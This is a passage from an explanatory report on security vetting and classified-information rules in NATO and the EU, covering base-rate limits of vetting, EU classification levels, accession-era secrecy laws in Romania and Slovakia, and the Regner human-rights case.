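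An invented example shows why the missing figure matters. Suppose 10,000 people apply for clearances and five of them will become traitors. Suppose also that the check catches 80 per cent of future traitors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future traitors | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Loyal people | about 500 | about 9,495 | 9,995 |
| Total | about 504 | about 9,496 | 10,000 |

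A flagged person has a 4 in 504 chance of being a traitor, or about 0.8 per cent. An authority that refused everyone on the list would turn away about 125 loyal people for each traitor. Traitors are rare, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms among the thousands of innocent people investigated.

The check still lowers the share of future traitors from one in 2,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 of those who pass. A state that guards very dangerous secrets and has plenty of applicants might accept turning away some loyal ones, but a small country with few engineers would find that harder.

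Investigators can also look more closely at the 504. If a second check were just as accurate and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would leave about three traitors and 25 loyal people on the list. In practice the errors would probably overlap, because someone with harmless debts will look suspicious both times.

The check probably catches fewer than the assumed 80 per cent of future traitors, because the American studies suggest that most spies turn only after they have their clearance. If four of the five future traitors have nothing in their past to find, and the check has an 80 per cent chance of catching the fifth, it will catch fewer than one traitor on average instead of four, and it will still flag 500 loyal people.

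### Deterrence and aftercare

Defenders of vetting reply that it has uses besides prediction. Someone who has answered detailed questions about money and foreign friends knows what the security staff are watching for, and may expect them to notice a sudden change. People with something to hide may never apply. The file also gives investigators a starting point if they later suspect someone, and lets them check whether an official's spending has risen above a known salary.

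Richards Heuer of the US Defense Security Service supports part of this argument in *The Insider Espionage Threat*. He writes that most people with access to secrets have the opportunity to betray them and many have a motive, but that morals, loyalty and fear of being caught stop all but a few. That fear was reasonable, because counterintelligence officers caught 26 per cent of the Americans arrested for espionage over a 20-year period before they gave anything away, and another 47 per cent in their first year of spying. But these figures cover only spies who were caught, and Heuer does not separate the effect of vetting from that of prison sentences or ordinary decency. Vetting plausibly deters some people, but nobody has measured how many.

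The case for aftercare is stronger, because it fits what researchers know about when people start spying. About three-quarters of the arrested Americans who held clearances had either volunteered to spy or been recruited by a close American friend who had volunteered. Heuer argues that a stressful event usually triggers the decision. Colleagues are well placed to notice such an event, and Herbig and Wiskoff report that warnings from colleagues led to the arrest of some spies. In other cases colleagues noticed something but kept quiet, and the spying continued. Herbig and Wiskoff recommend putting more effort into people who already have clearances and less into applicants.

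Aftercare also relies on people to report on themselves, which those with the most to hide are least likely to do. In 2011 Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old American defence contractor with a Top Secret clearance, began an affair with a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student. His clearance required him to disclose his contacts with foreigners. According to Herbig, he listed her on the forms but changed her name to a man's. He later gave her classified information, including details of nuclear war plans.

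## What does the EU require of members, candidates and outside partners?

The European Union's 27 member states share secrets about military missions, terrorism, sanctions and satellites. They began doing so on a large scale only around 2000, when the EU started to build its own defence policy, and they took much of their system from NATO. The Council of the EU, where the member states' ministers meet, adopted a full set of security regulations on 19 March 2001. The first part is called "Basic principles and minimum standards of security", a title NATO had already used in C-M(55)15. The Council also wrote that each member should be assured of "a common standard of protection", a phrase found in NATO's 1964 rules.

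Copying NATO was practical because eleven of the EU's fifteen members at the time belonged to the alliance and already had registries and vetting systems that met its standards. The EU also wanted NATO's documents, which NATO would release only to an organisation that protected them about as well as it did.

The Council replaced these regulations in 2011 and again two years later, with the Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013), usually cited as Decision 2013/488/EU. It is now preparing another replacement. The Council's Security Committee endorsed a text in November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2025), and by October 2026 ministers had a draft declaration to accompany it. The Council withheld the endorsed text from the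 public, so outsiders could not tell how much it differed from the 2013 rules.

### The EU's four levels

EU classified information (EUCI) has four levels, which correspond to NATO's. Each has a French and an English name.

| EU level | What disclosure could do | Some of the 2013 handling rules |
|---|---|---|
| TRÈS SECRET UE/EU TOP SECRET | Exceptionally grave prejudice to the essential interests of the EU or a member state | Special registries; no contracts with firms |
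| SECRET UE/EU SECRET | Serious harm to those interests | The Council itself approves the encryption products |
| CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL | Harm to those interests | Clearance, registration and a secured storage area |
| RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED | Disadvantage to the interests of the EU or a member state | A briefing but no clearance |

The EU requires a registry to log CONFIDENTIAL papers before they go out and when they arrive, whereas NATO leaves this to national rules. The EU also expects classified information to be sent electronically under approved encryption, with couriers and encrypted memory sticks as the alternative. Computer systems that handle information classified CONFIDENTIAL or above need protection against the faint electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off, which a nearby eavesdropper could use to reconstruct what is on a screen.

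### What binds the member states

Decision 2013/488/EU is based on the Council's power to organise its own work. It applies directly to the Council and its staff, but member states only have to "respect" it in accordance with their national laws. A Portuguese ministry could therefore argue that Portuguese law takes precedence.

In 2011, the member states strengthened their commitment by signing an agreement among themselves on classified information exchanged in the interests of the EU. It serves the same purpose as NATO's 1997 agreement. It also covers secrets that one member sends another in the EU's interest, even if they never pass through an EU institution.

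Each state names a national security authority for EU classified information (EUCI). Representatives of these authorities make up the Council's Security Committee, which examines security questions and makes recommendations to ministers. The Council's Secretary-General or a delegate chairs the committee. The European Commission, which is the EU's executive, and the EU's diplomatic service each send a representative.

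### How the EU clears its own staff

Suppose Elena Petrova, the fictional Bulgarian engineer, leaves the defence ministry for a job with the Council's secretariat in Brussels. The secretariat sends her questionnaire to Bulgaria, which investigates her. The investigation covers the same number of years as under NATO's rules, but the EU lists non-EU nationality as a possible source of pressure. Her Canadian passport therefore needs to be considered, even though Canada is a NATO ally.

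Bulgaria then reports whether it knows of anything that casts doubt on her loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. If it knows of nothing, the secretariat may, but need not, authorise her to see EUCI up to a stated level and until a stated date. If Bulgaria has doubts, Elena can ask the secretariat for a hearing, and the secretariat can ask Bulgaria to explain. If Bulgaria stands by its finding, the secretariat must refuse her access.

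If the secretariat learns after she starts work that she has become a security risk, it informs Bulgaria and can suspend her access without waiting for Bulgaria to act. Bulgaria alone decides whether to clear her former colleagues in Sofia, who read the same papers. Ministers may need no clearance, as in NATO.

When vetting is delayed, people can keep their access to classified information based on an old investigation. If someone applies to Bulgaria in time to renew a clearance and Bulgaria hasn't finished vetting them when it expires, Bulgaria may extend the clearance for up to twelve months. If the vetting still isn't finished by then, they must move to duties that require no clearance.

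### Inspection by agreement

Every year the Council approves a programme of assessment visits to member states, EU agencies and outside partners. For example, a Council of the EU register of papers lists a report that was before the Security Committee in February 2026, on a visit to the EU's asylum agency by the Council, the Commission and the diplomatic service. In June the committee received a report on the previous year's incidents and compromises of EU classified information.

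The Secretary-General can decide alone to inspect the Council's own buildings, but inspectors visiting a member state must work "jointly and in agreement with" its national security authority. An authority that expected an embarrassing result would have some room to delay or narrow a visit. The Security Committee, which recommends the programme of visits, is made up of these same national authorities. They may know best where to look, but each has a reason to be lenient with the others.

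After a leak, the state concerned has much the same duties as under NATO's rules, and the individual responsible may face disciplinary or criminal proceedings at home. The EU also has no procedure for suspending a member state's access if its authorities do their job badly.

### The attempt to write one set of rules

Decision 2013/488/EU covers the Council, and other EU institutions have their own rules. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, adopted its current rules in the *Decision of the High Representative of the Union for Foreign Affairs* (2023) and promised standards equivalent to those of the Council and the Commission. But equivalent standards can still differ in detail, and officials in different institutions constantly exchange documents.

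In March 2022 the Commission proposed a single information security regulation for all EU institutions, bodies and agencies. It would also cover unclassified information, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)119* divides into public use, normal and sensitive non-classified. *Regulation on security of EU information 2022 proposal*, a collection of papers from the civil-liberties group Statewatch, includes a warning that the plan could make confidentiality the default in EU administration.

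Both the Council and the European Parliament must approve the regulation, and more than four years later it is still not law. The Council's Security Committee has been redrafting it chapter by chapter. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Council was still revising a new article on managing classified meetings in late October 2026, for discussion on 5 November. Once the Council settles its position, it will have to negotiate with the Parliament.

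### Sensitive papers that nobody has classified

Much of the EU's confidential business takes place outside this system. Many Council papers are marked LIMITE, which restricts them to officials in the EU institutions and national governments. LIMITE is not a classification level, so readers need no security clearance and no registry counts the copies. The Council marked drafts of its new security rules LIMITE. It also circulated comments by five governments and the Commission on one draft as a LIMITE paper, leaving recipients responsible for any further distribution.

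The EU has good reason to classify sparingly, because the 27 governments have to consult their ministries on hundreds of drafts, often within days, and could hardly do so if each needed a vault and an accredited computer. But an outside power may learn more from an unclassified note on which governments are wavering over sanctions than from many RESTRICTED papers. Vetting and registries do little to protect such a note, or what ministers tell one another in an ordinary meeting.

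### Where the subject arises in accession talks

A country that wants to join the EU negotiates on EU law in chapters. Chapter 31, on foreign, security and defence policy, covers the protection of EUCI, along with sanctions and military missions. Every member state must agree before the EU opens or closes a chapter, so existing members have much the same leverage over a candidate as NATO's allies do.

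A candidate is legally an outside state until it joins. To receive EU classified information (EUCI) before then, it needs a security of information agreement with the EU and must accept assessment visits to check that its safeguards work. Inspectors can therefore examine a candidate's system years before accession, but they assess the candidate as an outside partner because the 2013 decision has no separate test for future members.

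Four of the present candidates signed such agreements long before they came close to joining.

| Candidate | Agreement with the EU signed | Position in relation to NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 2005 | Partner |
| Montenegro | 2010 | Member since 2017 |
| Albania | 2016 | Member since 2009 |
| Moldova | 2017 | Partner |

Montenegro and Albania had to set up a national security authority, registries and vetting for NATO, and can use much of the same system for the EU. Ukraine and Moldova have dealt with NATO's rules only as partners. Ukraine also has to protect its secrets during a war with Russia, whose intelligence services have a strong motive to recruit Ukrainian officials.

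The Commission reports on each candidate every year and grades its preparation chapter by chapter. For chapter 31, the grade depends heavily on how closely the candidate follows the EU's foreign policy, including its sanctions. A government could earn a good grade by voting with the EU at the United Nations even if its registries were in poor order.

New members also have to comply with the rules quickly. Croatia joined on 1 July 2013. That October, the Council brought Decision 2013/488/EU into force on the day it was published, without the usual delay, so that the rules would apply to Croatia in good time.

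### Agreements with outside states

The EU requires any outside state or organisation that receives EUCI to protect it at least as strictly as the 2013 decision does. Sharing information above RESTRICTED normally requires a security of information agreement, which the Council must approve. For RESTRICTED information, the Secretary-General can make a simpler administrative arrangement.

The Council decides on each release separately, so an agreement doesn't entitle the partner to any document. The Council considers what the information is, whether the partner needs it and what the EU stands to gain. If the information came from someone else, such as the French government, the secretariat must first obtain the originator's written consent. If nobody can establish who the originator was, the Council decides in the originator's place.

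The network is still growing. The Austrian Parliament's register of EU papers lists a draft decision of March 2026 to open talks with Armenia, and in August the EU's foreign policy chief recommended talks with New Zealand.

### The agreement with NATO, and the two members it left out

The EU and NATO signed an agreement on the security of information in Athens on 14 March 2003. Each agreed to protect the other's classified information and not to pass it to anyone else without the originator's consent. The EU needed access to NATO documents to run military operations with NATO's planners and headquarters, as it wanted to do, and to take over NATO's peacekeeping mission in Macedonia, which it did that same month.

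EU membership alone did not give a state access to those papers. In December 2002 EU leaders had accepted that the arrangements for using NATO's assets would apply only to EU members that belonged to NATO or to its Partnership for Peace, a programme of co-operation with other states, and had therefore made security agreements with NATO. Austria, Finland, Ireland and Sweden qualified as partners. Cyprus and Malta, which joined the EU in May 2004, belonged to neither. They could vote in the Council and receive EUCI, except EUCI that contained NATO secrets.

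The two countries were in this position for different reasons. Malta joined the Partnership for Peace in 1995 but left in 1996, after a change of government, because its new leaders thought membership incompatible with Maltese neutrality. It rejoined in 2008, which made exchanges with NATO possible. Cyprus cannot solve the problem by changing its own policy, because NATO needs Turkey's consent to admit a new partner and Turkey, a NATO member, does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus. Cyprus in turn has used its vote in the EU to hold up closer defence ties between the EU and Turkey.

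Cyprus has a national security authority, and the other EU members send it their classified information, so the dispute has little to do with how well it guards documents. But as long as Cyprus remains excluded, the EU cannot discuss NATO's classified papers with all 27 members present. The two organisations have worked around this with informal meetings and unclassified papers, which are poor substitutes when officials need to plan an operation together.

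### Galileo: sharing an asset instead of a document

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has an open signal that anyone with a suitable phone can use. It also has an encrypted signal, the public regulated service, for governments and users they authorise, such as armed forces, police and coastguards. This signal is harder to jam, and it is difficult for an enemy to fake it convincingly and send a ship or missile to the wrong place.

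Of the secrets that EU states share, this service is the most like a jointly held AI model, because its value lies in using it. A law of 2011, Decision 1104/2011/EU, gives every member state the right to unlimited and uninterrupted access anywhere in the world. A state that uses the service must first name a responsible authority, which has several tasks:

- It sorts users into groups and decides what access each group has.
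- It obtains the encryption keys from Galileo's security monitoring centre and distributes them.
- It makes sure that users protect their receivers and the technology inside them.
- It supervises the firms that make receivers, which also need authorisation from an EU security board.
- It acts as the point of contact for reports of jamming and other interference.

Export controls also apply, because a hostile state could take a receiver apart to study its security module, which handles the encryption.

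If a state loses a receiver, Galileo's operators can stop supplying it with new keys, and the receiver will eventually be unable to read the signal. Shared documents offer no such remedy, because their loss is permanent. The remedy also fails if someone steals the design of the security module, since that knowledge is as hard to recover as a leaked plan.

An outside state needs two agreements to use the service, one on protecting classified information and one on the terms of access to the signal. Even with both, its firms are not allowed to make security modules.

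#### What Britain lost

Britain helped to write these rules as a member state, then faced exclusion under them when it chose to leave the EU. It had paid about £1.2 billion towards Galileo, by its government's estimate, and British firms had built important parts of the satellites and worked on the encrypted service. During the departure talks in 2018, the Commission held that Britain could no longer share in the most sensitive security work and would have to negotiate for access to the encrypted signal like any other outside state.

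The British government replied that its vetting and safeguards would not change when it left. The Commission argued that the EU had built Galileo so as not to rely on anyone else for navigation, and that this independence would suffer if a non-member, however careful, knew the system's most sensitive details. Britain was unwilling to base its forces' navigation on a system whose security it could not inspect and whose rules it could no longer vote on. In late 2018 its prime minister, Theresa May, announced that the armed forces would not use the encrypted service.

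British firms lost the right to bid for the security-related contracts, and the EU moved a back-up security monitoring centre from England to Spain. In December 2020, alongside their trade deal, Britain and the EU signed a security of information agreement so they could keep exchanging classified documents, but they did not add the second agreement, on access to the signal. Britain had spent about two years studying whether to build its own satellite navigation system, at an expected cost of several billion pounds, but dropped the plan in September 2020.

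## How was the requirement applied to candidates, and what did it cost in openness?

The former communist states that applied to NATO in the 1990s had to build a security system that allies would trust while they were applying, whereas Britain already had one when it lost its role in Galileo. Their old governments had kept many secrets, but under different rules. Slovakia, for example, still had two classification levels where NATO had four.

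### The order of the steps

NATO first described what it wanted from new members in its *Study on Enlargement* (1995). In its passage on intelligence sharing, the study requires new members to be able to protect NATO's information to NATO standards. It also lists thirteen expectations of them, including following NATO's security rules, paying into the budget and sending staff. The allies declined to set fixed criteria for an invitation, but wrote that they would look for the will and ability to meet commitments "not only on paper but in practice".

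Czechia, Hungary and Poland joined on this basis in March 1999. The following month the allies adopted the Membership Action Plan, a programme of advice and yearly review for countries still hoping to join. The plan has five chapters, and the one on security requires only that candidates be able to protect "the most sensitive information" in line with NATO's security policy by the time they join.

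Each year a candidate wrote a programme that named the responsible bodies and, where useful, gave a timetable. NATO staff held workshops, and the alliance could offer courses on vetting and on the security of buildings, documents, industry and computers. The allies then wrote a progress report and discussed it with the candidate in the North Atlantic Council. Under the plan, candidates made every decision themselves and had no guarantee of an invitation. They were also encouraged to compare their laws with NATO's rules, and six of the nine countries then taking part passed a secrecy law between 1999 and 2002.

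Slovakia's defence minister, Pavol Kanis, called the protection of secrets the country's biggest problem in preparing for NATO, according to The Slovak Spectator, an English-language newspaper. He expected it to cost billions of crowns, but the government had so far set aside only 20 million, or about $465,000. The government planned a National Security Office with 150 to 200 staff. Some ministers and officials had wanted several bodies to share the oversight, but Ondrej Szabo, the official in charge of the preparations, said NATO wanted a single partner.

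In Slovakia, about 30 of the new staff would vet more than 2,000 officials in two years. Each investigator would have to complete about 33 cases a year, which would leave little time to interview neighbours and former colleagues. The questionnaire would ask officials whether they owed anyone more than 100,000 crowns (about $2,300), where they had stayed abroad, and whether an intelligence service had ever taken an interest in them. Protests from campaign groups forced the cabinet to withdraw a draft of the law in February 2001, and Slovakia adopted a law that May.

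In November 2002, NATO invited Slovakia and six other countries to join. When they signed their accession protocols on 26 March 2003, each handed over a detailed list of its unfinished reforms, with a timetable, according to *NATO Applicant States*, a report for the US Congress (Woehrel, Kim and Ek, 2003). The parliaments of all 19 members then had to ratify the protocols.

The 1997 agreement on the security of information came last. In the table below, the dates of the laws come from a November 2002 survey by Alasdair Roberts, a scholar of public administration at Syracuse University. The dates on which the agreement took effect come from the entry for the *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for the Security of Information* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

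| Country | Right-to-information law | Secrecy law | Joined NATO | 1997 agreement took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 1992 | 1995, amended 1999 | March 1999 | June 2000 |
| Czechia | 1999 | 1998 | March 1999 | December 1999 |
| Poland | 2001 | 1999 | March 1999 | October 1999 |
| Lithuania | 2000 | 1995 | March 2004 | October 2004 |
| Latvia | 1998 | 1997 | March 2004 | June 2004 |
| Estonia | 2000 | 1999, amended 2001 | March 2004 | January 2005 |
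| Slovakia | 2000 | 2001 | March 2004 | December 2006 |
| Slovenia | None by 2002 | 2001 | March 2004 | October 2004 |
| Bulgaria | 2000 | 2002 | March 2004 | November 2004 |
| Romania | 2001 | 2002 | March 2004 | December 2004 |
| Albania | 1999 | 1999 | April 2009 | June 2010 |
| North Macedonia | None by 2002 | No information | March 2020 | November 2021 |

Candidates passed a secrecy law, set up a new authority and carried out a first round of vetting before entry, but none joined the binding agreement until afterwards. Slovakia took almost three years to join it. Some older members took even longer, with Italy ratifying it in 2008 and Iceland in 2013, so joining late is poor evidence of carelessness. The database lists no accession by Montenegro, a member since 2017.

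Access to NATO's nuclear information required another treaty, which Bulgaria ratified in March 2006, almost two years after it joined the alliance, according to Verdragenbank's *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for co-operation regarding atomic information*.

### Romania, April 2002

Romania's first right-to-information law took effect in December 2001. Parliament was by then considering a secrecy bill for the second time, because the Constitutional Court had struck down an earlier version on procedural grounds in April.

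On 3 April 2002 Colonel Constantin Raicu, who was in charge of protecting state secrets at the Romanian Intelligence Service, went to see the Senate's legal committee. According to the Bucharest newspaper *Ziua*, Raicu told the senators that signals had arrived from Brussels that morning, and that Romania might face criticism there if they did not pass the bill before 16 April. He added that the service would accept the bill in any form, as long as it passed quickly. The committee approved the lower house's text.

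The full Senate followed within days. ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, reports in its statement *Romania Adopts Secrecy Law Under NATO Pressure* (2002) that the Senate voted on 8 April and ignored amendments from two parliamentary committees. Stoican (2002), in *Act on Classified Information Adopted and Promulgated as Matter of Urgency*, dates the vote to 11 April and adds that the president signed the law the same day. Both dates were before the deadline. The law did not take effect until 11 June, according to the official text, the Romanian Parliament's *Lege nr. 182 din 12 aprilie 2002 privind protecţia informaţiilor clasificate* (2002). Romania could therefore have spent several more weeks on the amendments and still had the law in force well before the Prague summit in November.

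The senators could not check what NATO wanted. NATO's published plan contained no such deadline, and the warning came from an officer whose service had an interest in a strong secrecy law. NATO officials may well have pressed Romania in private, but the only public evidence for the deadline is one newspaper's account of what Raicu told the committee.

Vetting applies mainly to people below the top of the state. The Romanian Parliament's *Law No 182*, as amended, guarantees the president, ministers, members of parliament and judges access to classified information once they have taken their oath. RFE/RL (2002) reported that in May 2002 the government announced a screening of intelligence officers who might see NATO secrets.

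Bulgaria adopted its law on 24 April, the same month as Romania. According to *April 24, 2002*, an article from the Bulgarian news agency BTA, the law was the country's first to use the concept of classified information, which covers state secrets, official secrets and secrets received from abroad. The foreign minister had reportedly defended the bill in parliament by saying that NATO's experts considered it one of the best from any candidate. In May a cross-party group of legislators challenged the law in court, arguing that it violated the constitutional right to information.

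### Did NATO ever keep a country out for this reason alone?

There is no public case of the allies refusing a candidate over its protection of classified information. In November 2002 they passed over three of the ten countries seeking membership: Croatia, Albania and Macedonia. Croatia had entered the Membership Action Plan only that May and was not yet eligible. The allies gave Albania and Macedonia only general advice to continue their reforms. Albania had passed its secrecy law three years before Bulgaria and Romania, so having the law early did not guarantee an invitation. Macedonia's long wait afterwards was mainly due to Greece's objection to its name.

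The allies also admitted countries that had not finished their work on secrecy. On 27 March 2003, the day after the seven invited states signed their protocols, a senior US State Department official told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that these states still had to make progress on protecting classified information, as well as on corruption, arms sales and the treatment of minorities. Woehrel and colleagues describe admission as ultimately a political decision and record that American officials put much weight on the candidates' support over Iraq.

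An ally may have cited poor security as one of several arguments for waiting, but NATO's discussions of candidates are confidential. A private warning could also have made a government hurry, as in Romania, without delaying its entry. A threat of delay could work if the candidate believed it, even if the allies would never have carried it out.

Finland and Sweden had much less to prepare because, as long-standing partners, they already met NATO's rules for outside states. They skipped the Membership Action Plan, and neither had to set up a new authority or vet thousands of officials from scratch. Finland joined on 4 April 2023, and its parliament approved the 1997 agreement and NATO's security policy on 20 June, according to the Finnish Government's *Valtioneuvoston asetus tietoturvallisuudesta Pohjois-Atlantin sopimuksen osapuolten välillä tehdystä sopimuksesta ja turvallisuussäännöistä*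 (2023). The agreement took effect for Finland on 23 August. Sweden's government decided to accede to it on 13 June 2024, three months after the country joined NATO, according to Utrikesdepartementet.

Despite its good security, Sweden waited twenty months between signing its NATO accession protocol and joining, while the seven countries that signed in March 2003 waited twelve. Turkey and Hungary delayed Sweden's entry, and Turkey's main complaint was about Kurdish groups in Sweden.

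### What the critics objected to

Roberts argued in 2002 that NATO's policy reached much too far into national life. The latest version available to researchers dated from 1964. Its minimum standards covered sensitive information throughout a member's government, whether or not it concerned NATO. A state that followed them closely would need the same system for its agriculture ministry as for its general staff. Some allies had raised this objection when they drafted the policy in the 1950s. Denmark thought NATO was overreaching by setting rules for information that did not belong to NATO, and Italy expected constitutional difficulties.

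Roberts also thought the policy favoured secrecy too much in doubtful cases. NATO's RESTRICTED level covers information of little importance to security, and several candidates adopted the same level across their whole government. Czech law allowed officials to restrict information if its disclosure would be unfavourable to the republic. In Slovenia, officials could do so if disclosure could harm the work of a government agency, as a report on the agency's wasteful spending might well do. In 1957 Denmark proposed simplifying NATO's levels because it believed they encouraged officials to classify too much, but most other members refused.

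Originator control also limits openness. A right-to-information law usually requires officials to weigh the harm of releasing a document against the public's interest in reading it, but they cannot release a document from an ally without that ally's consent, however harmless it is. This affected long-standing democracies as well as candidates. In 2001 Canada gave its government the power to end appeals against decisions to withhold information received from allies. The EU removed many classified documents from its public access rules in August 2000, a month after it made a co-operation agreement with NATO.

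The public could not read the policy behind these changes, although it was unclassified. In February 2002 the NATO Office of Security refused to release it, saying that only people who needed it for official NATO purposes could have it. NATO also told its members to withhold their copies, and several governments refused requests under their own right-to-information laws. Romanians who doubted that NATO required such a broad law could not check. Roberts drew on the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who held that a state may keep secrets only if it decides in public on the rules for keeping them.

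### How far the replies succeed

There is a strong practical case for a common national system, because the same official may work on both NATO and national plans, using the same safe, computer and clearance. A ministry that protected its own papers carelessly would probably expose some NATO secrets contained in them. According to NATO's current policy, which the Finnish Government published with its decree, the alliance's procedures work best when an equivalent national system supports them. These reasons justify common standards for vetting and registries, but they are a much weaker justification for a classification level that an agency can use to avoid embarrassment.

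Governments may also have wanted more secrecy than NATO required. Hungary, Lithuania, Latvia and Czechia had secrecy laws before the Membership Action Plan existed, and any state with an army needs some such law. The plan mentions only the most sensitive information, though it refers to a policy that covers all four classification levels. NATO tells its own bodies, in a later directive, to limit what they classify and to put sensitive details in appendices so that the main text can circulate more widely. A minister who wanted to hide trivial matters could still blame the alliance, and NATO made that easier by refusing to publish its policy.

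NATO has since published the rules. It released the current version under a 2021 disclosure notice, and Finland printed the whole text in Finnish and English in its treaty series. The current version also has a clearer scope. It covers the information protected by the 1997 agreement, exchanges with outside states and organisations, and classified information entrusted to firms and other outsiders. Finnish legislators could therefore read the published rules before accepting them. Publication came almost two decades too late for the Romanian senators, whose law is still in force with amendments.

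### Refusing people on secret evidence

The rush to legislate also affected the people who had to be vetted. In 1999, Poland's ombudsman questioned whether the rules on who could get a clearance were constitutional. In Czechia, the 1998 law in principle prohibited the national security authority from telling applicants why it had refused them, and gave them no right to go to court. The Czech Constitutional Court ruled in July 2001 that the state could not set aside basic rights even in these cases, and told parliament to write new rules. A law that let courts review such decisions took effect in January 2006, almost seven years after the country joined NATO.

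The new law still allowed the authority to keep its evidence secret. In *Case of Regner v. the Czech Republic* (2017), seventeen judges of the European Court of Human Rights considered whether a person could get a fair hearing under that law.

Václav Regner became head of property administration at the Czech defence ministry in January 2005 and received a clearance for SECRET that July. In October the intelligence service sent the national security authority a report about him. The authority investigated and revoked his clearance in September 2006. It found that he had failed to declare company directorships and foreign bank accounts. It also considered him a security risk because of the intelligence report, which it could not legally show him. When he appealed, the head of the authority dropped the first reason and kept the second, so Regner had to contest the decision without seeing the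 report it was based on.

Regner told a Prague court that he suspected military intelligence of taking revenge for his refusal to co-operate with it beyond his legal duties. The Supreme Administrative Court read the report and said it had nothing to do with any such refusal, but the court could not tell him what the report contained. He lost in three Czech courts. In March 2011, after the last of these rulings, prosecutors charged him and 51 other people over the rigging of defence ministry contracts. A court convicted him in 2014 and sentenced him to three years in prison. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2016 but suspended the sentence.

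The Czech government argued that a clearance was a privilege, so the right to a fair hearing did not apply. The European judges rejected this argument by fifteen votes to two. They agreed that nobody has a right to see state secrets, but held that Regner was entitled to a fair hearing about losing his clearance because he could not do his job without it.

The European Court of Human Rights held, by ten votes to seven, that Regner had received a fair hearing. The majority accepted that he had been at a disadvantage but thought the Czech courts had made up for it. Czech judges could read every document on which the security authority had relied, order the release of papers that did not deserve their classification, and overturn an arbitrary decision. They could also look for flaws that Regner had not raised. The intelligence report on him had only the lowest Czech classification, but the majority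 did not think this obliged the authorities to disclose it. The majority added that it would have been desirable to give him at least a summary of the accusations.

The Czech courts saw the intelligence service's report but not the file behind it, which the service kept. Regner argued that even an unbiased judge could be misled by a report that nobody could challenge.

Five of the dissenting judges, including the court's president, Guido Raimondi, thought the complete silence about the reasons made the whole procedure unfair. They wrote that telling a man he is suspected of corruption would hardly reveal how the intelligence service works, and would not put him much more on his guard, since losing his clearance has already warned him. They asked what would happen to an official whose accusers had invented the evidence. They also pointed to a British immigration officer who lost his clearance.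 The authorities told him that the police had arrested his cousin for terrorist activities, and a special advocate, a lawyer with access to secret documents, represented his interests.

Another dissenter, Georgios Serghides, objected that judges who take over a person's defence no longer look impartial. He also cited a 2010 Lithuanian case in which the same court found a violation. Police had taken away a man's gun licence because of a secret file, and the Lithuanian judges had read the file without showing it to him. The majority in Regner's case mentioned that judgment but did not explain why they reached a different result.

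Regner's conviction suggests that the authority was right to distrust him, but the procedure also has to protect innocent people. There may be many of them, since most people a vetting system flags are loyal. An innocent official with an odd-looking bank transfer could often explain it in a few minutes if told that it was the problem. The short summary the five judges proposed would do the state little harm in most cases, though in a few it could expose an informer. Preziosi (2017), a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham, called the judgment controversial.

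The European Court of Human Rights compared the law in thirty European states and found that some lack the protection Regner had, allowing no judicial review when the authorities refuse or withdraw a clearance. It later applied the test from Regner's case to Turkey, a NATO member since 1952, in *Aydoğan and Dara Radyo Televizyon Yayıncılık Anonim Şirketi v. Turkey*. The Turkish authorities had refused the applicants a clearance they needed for a broadcasting licence. The Turkish court had relied on documents that the applicants never saw, even in summary, and its judgment did not assess whether the refusal was justified.

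## What were the disputes of 2002-2004 about former communist intelligence officers?

The new authorities had to vet officers who had served in communist secret services until 1989. Those services had spied on NATO members, and most had answered to Moscow. Many officers kept their jobs when communism fell because the new governments needed intelligence at once and had few other people who knew how to collect it. As seven countries prepared to join NATO, governments, journalists and local politicians argued over which of these officers could be trusted with its secrets.

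### Romania: a bar for proven repression

On 13 May 2002 the Romanian government announced that intelligence officials would need a certificate from its national security authority to see NATO documents. The authority would refuse anyone proven to have taken part in political repression alongside the Securitate, the communist secret police. Romanian and Western newspapers had been suggesting that NATO might withhold secrets because former Securitate officers still worked in military intelligence. The government's spokesman said the measure simply followed the timetable Romania had drawn up with NATO.

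The ban was narrow and did not cover an officer who had spent the 1980s recruiting sources in NATO embassies but had never persecuted a Romanian, even though the allies had more reason to fear him than to fear a retired interrogator.

The journalist Cornel Ivanciuc told RFE/RL, a US government-funded broadcaster, that the press had found nine former Securitate officers in senior posts in military intelligence, all apparently involved in repression. General Gheorghe Rotaru, the head of that service, admitted that at least some of the nine had briefly worked outside the defence ministry's own structures. He also announced that about 53,000 army personnel who dealt with NATO officials had obtained a clearance over the past two years, but did not say how many had failed.

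Outsiders could not tell whether the system was strict without knowing the number of refusals, but the pace of Romania's checks suggests that many were light. Slovakia planned for each investigator to complete about 33 cases a year. At that rate, Romania would have needed about 800 investigators.

The dispute continued through the summer of 2002. On 24 June, former president Emil Constantinescu accused the government of rehiring officers he had dismissed. When the council in charge of the Securitate archives said it would publish the names of former Securitate officers in public office, members of the governing party called the plan illegal. A politician from the extremist Greater Romania Party then accused three council members of being foreign agents, according to *Romania*, a report from the Institute for War and Peace Reporting. Romanian defence officials said NATO had never asked them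 about Securitate officers in the army. NATO invited Romania to join that November.

### Slovakia: a dispute about the head of vetting

Ján Mojžiš became the first director of Slovakia's National Security Office in 2001, when he was under 30 and too young to have had a career under communism. Slovak law did not bar former members of the StB, the Czechoslovak secret police, from seeing classified information. Mojžiš said in *Slovak Security Office Director Discusses System of Security Screening* (Vrazda, 2001) that he would examine whether they could be blackmailed and whether they had links with foreign intelligence services or ties to half-legal business. His office employed one former StB member, a cryptologist.

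On 5 August 2003 the prime minister, Mikuláš Dzurinda, announced that a secret group was trying to discredit the Slovak Intelligence Service and his own party. An opposition politician published a list of seven supposed members, including Mojžiš. Dzurinda asked the cabinet to dismiss Mojžiš but lost the vote on 10 September. He then sacked the defence minister, Ivan Šimko, who had refused to support the dismissal. The cabinet removed Mojžiš on 2 October. Dzurinda had accused him of corruption but refused to produce evidence, according to The Irish Times' *Slovakia sacks head of security watchdog*.

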